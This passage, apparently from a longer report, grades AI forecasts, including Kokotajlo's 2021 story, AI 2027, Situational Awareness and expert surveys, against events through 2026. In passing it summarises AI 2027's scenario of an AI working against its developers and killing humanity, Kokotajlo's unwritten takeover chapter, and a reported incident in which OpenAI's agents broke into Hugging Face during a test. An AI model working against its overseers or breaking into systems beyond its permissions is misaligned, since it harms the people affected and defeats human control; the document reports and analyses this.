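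The grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after comments from Eli Lifland, who was about to publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Some claims were too vague to grade reliably. For example, ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between late 2023 and late 2024, but one reader thought it was completely correct to predict that hype would fade in 2024 and that chatbots would gain users more slowly.

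For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of its 69 graded predictions, 33 (48%) were fully right. With half credit for partly right predictions, it scored 57%. Kokotajlo scored 67% with half credit, although he made most of his claims further in advance. He has somewhat of an advantage in this comparison because his 35 claims include easy ones such as "the hype is building", while the annual predictions have to be falsifiable.

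### What he saw coming

The story's best prediction is probably that in 2025 making models bigger is no longer "cool" and developers make them run longer before they answer. In late 2024, companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Kokotajlo also described "bureaucracies" in which several models call on one another and check each other's work, much as AI agents do now.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo how he had made his predictions. He said he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text well can be retrained to hold a conversation. It can then write notes to itself while it works on a harder problem, and several such models can divide up the work. He thought he had been lucky to get the years right.

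Collier also credits him with predicting that AI companies would soon earn enough to cover the cost of training their models. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current revenue projected over a year) passed $2 billion at the end of 2023. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and says the number is already in the billions.

Some events happened earlier than in the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not 2024, and that AI succeeded at Diplomacy that same year, not in 2025, although the human players didn't know that one of their opponents was an AI. The blog also says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and immediately qualifies the remark, but this isn't an outsider's verdict, because the blog belongs to Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

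### What went wrong

Kokotajlo was right that assistants would start to work around 2026, but wrong about how developers would build them. He expected companies to combine language models with the game-playing systems of the 2010s and train them on more and more games. Developers instead trained them on coding, mathematics and web research problems. He told Collier he hadn't considered how expensive it is for a model to process video, or how little extra money a company would make from a chatbot that could play Minecraft. He thought he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business.

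The chip shortage didn't ease in 2024 either. Companies were building many new factories, but nearly all were late, and the shortage of some components, such as high-speed memory, got worse.

Kokotajlo's largest miss was propaganda. He expected political campaigns and governments to use AI for it on a huge scale, and conservatives to build their own internet with its own email and payment systems. In 2021, he thought technology companies were using their moderation rules to favour the left, and he assumed they would automate this and provoke a backlash. Instead, many of them stopped doing it, some supported Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Kokotajlo concedes that he was probably wrong. He adds that AI propaganda might be exactly as large as he predicted without anybody realising it, but if that is possible, his prediction was too vague to grade.

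### Technical and social claims

The person who graded the 35 claims had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society. A selection of the story's larger claims supports this only in part:

| Subject | Claim, with its year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Large models become chatbots (2022) | Right |
| Abilities | Models run longer before answering (2025) | Right |
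| Abilities | Assistants do useful work (2026) | Right |
| Methods | Training on games produces agents (2025–26) | Wrong |
| Industry | Revenue soon repays training costs (2023) | Right |
| Industry | The chip shortage eases (2024) | Wrong |
| Use | Hundreds of millions talk to chatbots (2026) | Too low |
| Government | Export controls on chips (2024) | Right, but they came in 2022 |
| Politics | Kamala Harris wins an election (2024) | Donald Trump won |
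| Politics | AI propaganda transforms public debate (2024–26) | Not visibly |
| Politics | Separate internets for left and right (2026) | Wrong |

Kokotajlo seems to have predicted well when many companies had an obvious reason to take the next step and the means to do so. He did worse when the outcome depended on what a few powerful people would choose, or on costs he hadn't worked out. Forecasters in the 1960s made a similar mistake about the spread of nuclear weapons. The difference between social and technical claims may explain his results less well. His claims about politics did badly, but those about revenue and customers, which are also social, did well, and two of his misses, on games and chip factories, were technical.

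The published story also stops just before its most important events. Kokotajlo later wrote that in 2021 he thought AGI would probably arrive around 2029. In his unfinished chapter on 2027, AI took over, and a singularity would have followed by 2029. He left the chapter out because he found the takeover difficult to write. The good grades therefore cover only the years before the takeover.

### The course of *AI 2027*

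Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* by the same method as the 2021 story, with help from trend lines, war games and expert comments. They worked through the story period by period until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In 2025, its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, and by early 2026 it has automated much of its coding. In mid-2026, China's leaders combine the country's AI projects to catch up, and in early 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. AI takes over all the coding and then the research, and by the end of 2027 OpenBrain has a superintelligence.

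The story splits into two endings when researchers find evidence that their AI is working against them. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills all humans to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and a small committee ends up controlling an obedient superintelligence. The authors say they had no particular ending in mind when they wrote the race, but added the slowdown because they wanted a more hopeful one. The slowdown therefore deserves less weight as a forecast, since writing it was closer to working back from a chosen ending.

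The title of AI 2027 has also misled people. In November 2025, the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be unlikely, because a forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance, and every other year less, thinks there is an 85% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

### Grading the pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by AI Futures Project in February 2026, grades the project's own predictions for 2025. For each quantitative prediction, it estimates how fast the real world was moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 50% means that something took twice as long as it did in the scenario. The overall pace was about 65%.

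Some individual results were far from this average. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for AI to fix, the story had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the story's leading companies had reached that level in June. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Forecasters surveyed about 2025 also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

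To see what a pace of 65% would mean for later events, divide the number of months in the story by 0.65. The story begins in April 2025, and its rise from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, or months 21 to 33:

$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \qquad\qquad \frac{33}{0.65} \approx 51$$

The rise would then last from about December 2027 to July 2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and the number of researchers to slow, so they pushed the rise even later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

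The overall figure depends heavily on how one combines the results. It averages the predictions within each category first, because 7 of the 15 were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 would have been 75%. The choice of comparison also matters. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the longest coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take humans. Progress on this measure was at 66% of the pace in the scenario's published graph, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical result from the scenario's model, the pace was 104%.

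The worst grade was for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. *AI 2027* overestimated uplift in early 2025. METR later ran a trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Uplift had grown, but there was almost no growth when measured from the original estimate.

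In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one author likewise attributed the low grade mostly to this change of mind about the level of uplift, not its growth rate. The grade is therefore a poor guide to the growth of uplift, which drives the rest of the story.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. It also dropped the older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, where the scenario had been far too optimistic. Part of the increase may therefore come from this change rather than from events speeding up.

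A story of this kind may move faster than events even if its authors judge every stage well. Suppose each of ten stages has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking six. If a writer chooses the most likely duration for every stage, the story will finish in 20 months. But the stages take 3.6 months on average, or 36 months in all, so the real world would appear to be moving at 56% of the story's pace. This doesn't always happen, since the 2021 story was too slow in places, but a real-world pace of 65% to 90% of the story's doesn't by itself show that the authors misunderstood the technology.

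### Wrong speed and wrong events

If events happen in the predicted order but late, a reader can keep the story and change the dates. If different events happen, changing the dates won't help. The authors' two gradings contain both kinds of error:

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that impress but often fail (mid-2025) | Broadly as described | None |
| Leading AI companies worth $500 billion (June 2025) | October 2025 for OpenAI | Speed |
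| Much of the coding automated (early 2026) | The authors call this part "very on-point" | Little or none |
| Best Chinese models six months behind (mid-2026) | About four months | Small |
| China brings its AI projects together (mid-2026) | No sign by August 2026 | Content, or speed |
| OpenBrain secure against criminal hackers and insiders (mid-2026) | The authors doubt that any leading company is | Content, or speed |
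| OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals (late 2025) | A lead of zero to two months | Content |

The two kinds can be hard to tell apart before the period a scenario covers has ended. In August 2026, the authors counted China's failure to "wake up" as a miss. But if everything in the scenario were happening at 75% of the predicted speed, the events predicted for mid-2026 would happen near the end of that year, so this one would not yet be overdue. However, slower progress on a benchmark is no particular reason to expect Chinese politics to move more slowly too.

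The clearest error in the content of *AI 2027* is the size of the lead between companies, which affects much of the later story. A company can stop for three months to check its models and still be in front if it is nine months ahead, but not if it is one month ahead. When several companies are close together, the decisions of any one company's leaders also matter less, yet both endings of the scenario depend on a decision inside OpenBrain.

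Safety problems may also have arrived out of order. *AI 2027* predicted no incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of the previous two years, unless users had provoked them. The authors admit that xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 may count against this prediction, though users had partly encouraged it. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, an independent comparison, is subtitled "The Alignment Problems Arrived First", and later events give this claim some support. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In the scenario, nothing like that happens until the AIs are much more capable. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, about a year before OpenBrain has to choose between racing and slowing down in the scenario.

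### Five months ahead, or a hundredfold behind

In November 2026, the authors concluded that events had moved ahead of their story in one important respect. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much its AI was speeding up its work. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they found that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI.

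Naam gives METR's central figure for the faster pace as 1.9 times the earlier one, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. The part due to AI is then:

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrived at 1.7 and calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined a superhuman AI researcher as one that a company would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers.

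In February, uplift had been the item furthest behind the story, but by November a closely related measure was ahead of it. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors expected AI to write code autonomously only in the early 2030s. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, even his version of their model put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November at less than 4%.

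When something happens that had a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the measurement could be wrong. The authors focused on possible errors in their model. But outsiders can't fully check the measurement, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. He estimates that AI can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his own adjustments) and about nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability. By his estimate, *AI 2027* overstates the length of real tasks that AI can complete more than a hundredfold. *AI 2027* predicted that real work would be harder than benchmarks, but not by that much. A factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings, so if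 the length doubled every four months, the real world would be more than two years behind the scenario.

Both findings could be true, because METR measured how fast a company's models improve on well-specified tests, while Naam looked at the length of ordinary tasks that AI can do alone. Researchers who hand over hundreds of short tasks a day and check the results might well make progress faster. In that case, *AI 2027* would be roughly right about the acceleration but wrong about its cause, since the scenario's OpenBrain speeds up by using agents that work alone for long periods. This would matter for 2027, because a process that needs people to check it every few minutes should be easier to stop, and those people may also limit its speed.

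Some of the acceleration may not come from AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending explains much of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause.

Tadepalli mainly objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence much later would accept that AI can speed up such research, but they doubt that AI that excels at it would quickly master everything else, because other fields need data that take time to collect. If they are right, the first half of *AI 2027* could come true on schedule and the second half could take decades.

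In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees that events are ahead of the story's timeline, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds that when progress is exponential, small changes in how quickly it accelerates can move the dates a lot.

### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is a long essay rather than a year-by-year story, and it argues mainly by extending trends in computing power and algorithms. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected the American government to take over its development in a programme he named The Project. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* places him among the more aggressive forecasters, but adds that expert opinion overall has been moving towards his view.

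*How did Leopold do*, a grading from early 2026, calls revenue his clearest miss. He had predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure at the time of the grading was $60 billion. If revenue is growing fivefold a year, it takes about four months to go from $60 billion to $100 billion, so this is a small error in timing. A commenter who keeps a running scorecard of the essay's claims counted three on track (AI's abilities, the growth in computing, and capital spending), one wrong, and two still open (AGI by 2027 and The Project).

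The wrong claim was that openly available models would fade. The commenter estimates that the best of them are only about three to six months behind the leading models. *AI 2027* contains a similar mistake about OpenBrain's lead. In both cases, the forecasters were good at predicting what the best AI could do, but they expected its makers to pull away from their rivals, who instead kept up.

The agreement between the two forecasts on AGI in 2027 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner worked at the same company and extended many of the same trends. They could easily both be wrong for the same reason.

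### Vivid stories and new questions

The usual objection to scenarios is that people find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although the combined events can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion made a suspension easier to believe by giving the forecasters a reason for it.

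*AI 2027* gives a reason for nearly everything in it, so readers will probably find it more convincing than it deserves. Kokotajlo admits that a full story is far less likely to come true than a few specific claims. But he thinks detail can also correct people's judgement, because writing out every step may show them that an outcome they dismissed makes sense, or that one they expected doesn't.

His readers' reaction to the 2021 story can support either side. Many who thought AGI was at least 20 years away told him the story seemed about right. He believes they hadn't noticed its implication that a world with such capable AI in 2026 would be close to a takeover. Perhaps the story exposed a contradiction in what they believed. Or perhaps each step felt natural once they had accepted the one before, and they never asked how likely the whole story was.

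Collier found the later parts of *AI 2027* implausible but was worried by how well the 2021 story had matched events. Kokotajlo told her that his record should count for something but not everything, because *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more technological changes, including the intelligence explosion. His answer is sensible. He predicted several steps correctly when each was a modest extension of existing methods, and that skill may not carry over to steps that AI itself would take.

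His best defence of scenarios is that writing them raises questions nobody has asked. While writing the chapter on 2026, he had to decide what chatbots would say when millions of people asked them about their feelings. He says he thought of the question only because the story had reached that point, and that nobody had asked it at the time. People had long wondered whether machines could have feelings, but what companies would train them to say about it was a newer question. He reasoned that companies would first make chatbots deny having feelings, that users would find this boring, and that the market would favour more interesting answers.

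This was about half right. Companies started with flat denials and later moved away from them. But Collier argues that Anthropic and xAI gave their chatbots distinctive characters out of conviction rather than in response to customer demand, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on the market. He also missed a feedback loop, in which people post strange conversations online and later models learn from them. Still, anyone who read the story in 2021 had several years to think about a question that AI companies later had to answer.

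A list of probability forecasts probably would not have raised that question. In *50* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Lifland said he and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* because they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

But writing a story raises only the questions that its plot depends on. In his chapter on 2026, Kokotajlo had assistants playing video games with their users, but he didn't ask what that would cost. *AI 2027* offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which is a good way to find questions that its own story missed. In that story, OpenBrain is months ahead of its American rivals, so *AI 2027* had less need to work out how several companies in a near tie might agree to slow down together. By November 2026, OpenAI's leaders were asking for such an agreement.

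## Surveys and probability forecasts of AI progress

Survey organisers can limit themselves to questions that events will settle, while scenario writers have to say something about every step of the plot. Since 2021, several groups have asked large numbers of people precisely defined questions about AI, mostly looking one to four years ahead, and have then scored the answers.

### The tournament of 2022

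The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests about world politics. Participants first made their own forecasts and then argued in teams.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives scores for the 38 of 172 questions that have been resolved. Three of them concerned AI performance on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July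 2025.

| What happened | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The four misses probably shouldn't count as separate failures, because one belief, that AI would get better at reading and reasoning only slowly, could have caused all of them.

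The participants expected too little progress in AI but too much in two climate technologies. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Their predictions of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were at least 30 times the actual amount. The experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

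AI experts don't always predict AI progress more accurately than skilled forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that skilled forecasters underestimated AI progress in two contests that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised from 2021 onwards, and that experts underestimated it even more.

Individual participants in FRI's tournament did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

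### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast 11 facts about AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of the 421 participants, most of whom had found the survey through X or the site's newsletter. They were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

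Some participants also gave 80% intervals, ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
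| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 906 intervals contained the result, which suggests very good calibration. The evidence for this is closer to seven observations than to 906, because everyone answered the same seven questions. For example, one surprising revenue result fell outside the intervals of more than 40% of the forecasters.

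The revenue forecasts started from a combined $4.7 billion a year for the three companies, which included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By December, their combined revenue was about $6.4 billion a year. Many people expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the error.

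Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she predicted about $17 billion. She was also too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath. She notes that this pattern is the opposite of the usual view, which is that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

Four other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that it would raise the rating for hacking, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. Nobody could score the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its list of risks.

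Public predictions by well-known people erred mostly by overestimating progress. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded a collection of them, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 (mostly false) and another that AI would score 75% on the Humanity's Last Exam test (the best score was 37.2%). Taylor notes a selection effect, because people who expect little to happen next year seldom announce it.

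### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public each month, as described in its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

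The experts' error is smaller than it sounds, because the test set had only 15 problems. A score of 14% is about two problems, and 33% is five. For a model that solves five of 15, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. Earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two. But *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which is much harder to attribute to the small sample.

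METR's time horizon is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured in human working time, and METR reports it at 50% and 80% reliability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

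The median expert also gave an even chance that an eight-hour horizon would arrive by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 takes about one and a quarter doublings, or one every two and a half to three years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025, at 50% reliability, at roughly three and a half months. The experts seem more likely to have answered the two questions separately, without checking that their answers were consistent, than to have expected the trend to nearly stop after 2026.

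In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, would be 24 hours. By early March this already seemed clearly too low to her (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The forecast may be impossible to grade. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, came with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Mythos then reached about 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR would need longer tasks to tell whether Cotra's forecast is right, far too low or slightly too high.

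Revenue again exceeded forecasts. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the companies had passed $100 billion by July. His own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out to be too high. His earlier forecasts were mostly too low, partly because he often set them halfway between the old trend and a faster one that began in 2024 and then continued.

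Forecasts about AI in mathematics have been both too early and too late. One forecaster in Taylor's collection gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians could take several years to validate the proof. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

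AI's progress on the tasks in Cotra's other forecasts was uneven. She named five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. When she checked in August, several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, but she could find no clear case of one organising a children's birthday party. Overall, she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. This pace may not apply to other things people do, because she had chosen tasks partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

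Forecasters also underestimated the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic, which METR put at close to twice the earlier pace. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while METR's range started at 1.3. In informal polls described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had answered quickly and a speed-up in one person's work doesn't mean the company's research speeds up as much.

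### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of when AI will match people in general span most of a century, and much of the spread comes from definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. The change in wording moved the date by 69 years, although the two dates ought to be close because machines that can do every task can do every job.

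FRI's panel defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two questions about AGI. The easier one requires a single system to pass for human in a text conversation, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one includes a tougher conversation test, difficult programming problems and the assembly of a model car. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

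| Who | What has to exist | Date by which the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Participants reviewed by Epoch AI | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| FRI's superforecasters, 2026 | AGI as FRI defines it | 2047, if before 2100 |
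| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| FRI's experts, 2026 | AGI as FRI defines it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |

Different definitions can't explain the whole gap, since Epoch's participants and the AI researchers answered nearly the same question and their forecasts differ by 17 years. People who follow a newsletter about AI progress probably expect more progress than researchers in general do, and they also answered about a year later.

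The experts' date of 2050 is the median arrival year if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s.

FRI's question is settled by whether most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, which at least guarantees an answer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that, in an earlier survey using a similar method, FRI asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and then reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose a panelist thinks slow progress has a 60% chance, and that everyone will agree in 2030 on whether it happened. In her view, the share of panelists choosing "slow" will be either 100% or zero. She could reasonably answer 60%, the average,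 or 100%, the most likely result, so a reader can't recover her probability from her answer.

### Agreeing about next year

People who disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive often expect similar benchmark scores. In Epoch's review, those who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 forecast higher scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that general AI will take much longer to arrive. They disagree mainly about how much people can infer from benchmark scores about progress towards general AI.

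Suppose two people agree that the time horizon is 16 hours and will double every six months for the next year, reaching 64 hours. One thinks that this pace will continue and that general AI needs a horizon of a working month, or 160 hours, which is 3.3 doublings and 20 months away. The other thinks that general AI needs a horizon of ten years of work, or about 20,000 hours, and that each doubling after the first year will take two years, which puts it 10.3 doublings and almost 18 years away. Their forecasts for next year will get the same score, so they still won't know who is right about general AI. The economists who disagreed about growth had a related problem, because they disagreed mostly about what AI would do to the economy and hardly at all about how capable it would become.

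It would help to find early results that both people worried about AI and sceptics expect to be informative. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to look for questions about such results. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) suggests which results might be informative. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, experts would put the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress at 20.5%, and superforecasters at 18%. They would learn little from AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many already expected it. The 2025 survey's forecasts for RE-Bench were also almost perfect.

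### Accuracy at long range

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that the experts on average did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. He and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Most of the forecast dates for general AI are later than 2031, which is five years from 2026.

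The decline varies by subject. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5 to 25 years. Specialists beat other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The researchers had chosen things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI's abilities and revenue change much faster.

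A good short-range record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster about the long run. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to long-run questions, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. When FRI compared the short-range scores of participants in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of the main risks by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero, so short-range accuracy gave little reason to favour either low or high estimates of risk. More of the tournament's questions close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% probability and experts 9%.

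### What nobody asked

A survey can only measure how well people forecast the outcomes it includes. The survey for 2025 had five questions about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's risk ratings, one about revenue and one about public concern. It had no question about how far apart the leading companies would be, which is where *AI 2027* made its clearest error of content. A forecaster could have answered all 11 questions perfectly and still wrongly expected one company to be most of a year ahead.

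Cotra's forecasts for 2026 gave a 0.5% chance to an unrecoverable loss of control, meaning AI systems that even the US military could not stop, but included no question about a loss of control that people could recover from. The 0.5% forecast will probably get an excellent score, but readers could not have used it to anticipate that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face in July, or that OpenAI would later pause training.

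Organisers prefer questions with clear answers, which are easiest to write about things that somebody already measures. Organisers can now ask many more such questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions and cost far less than a team of superforecasters. It is much less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how a law would affect wages if it passed. In FRI's tests about a year before that article, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions.

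## Plans made today around an expected transition

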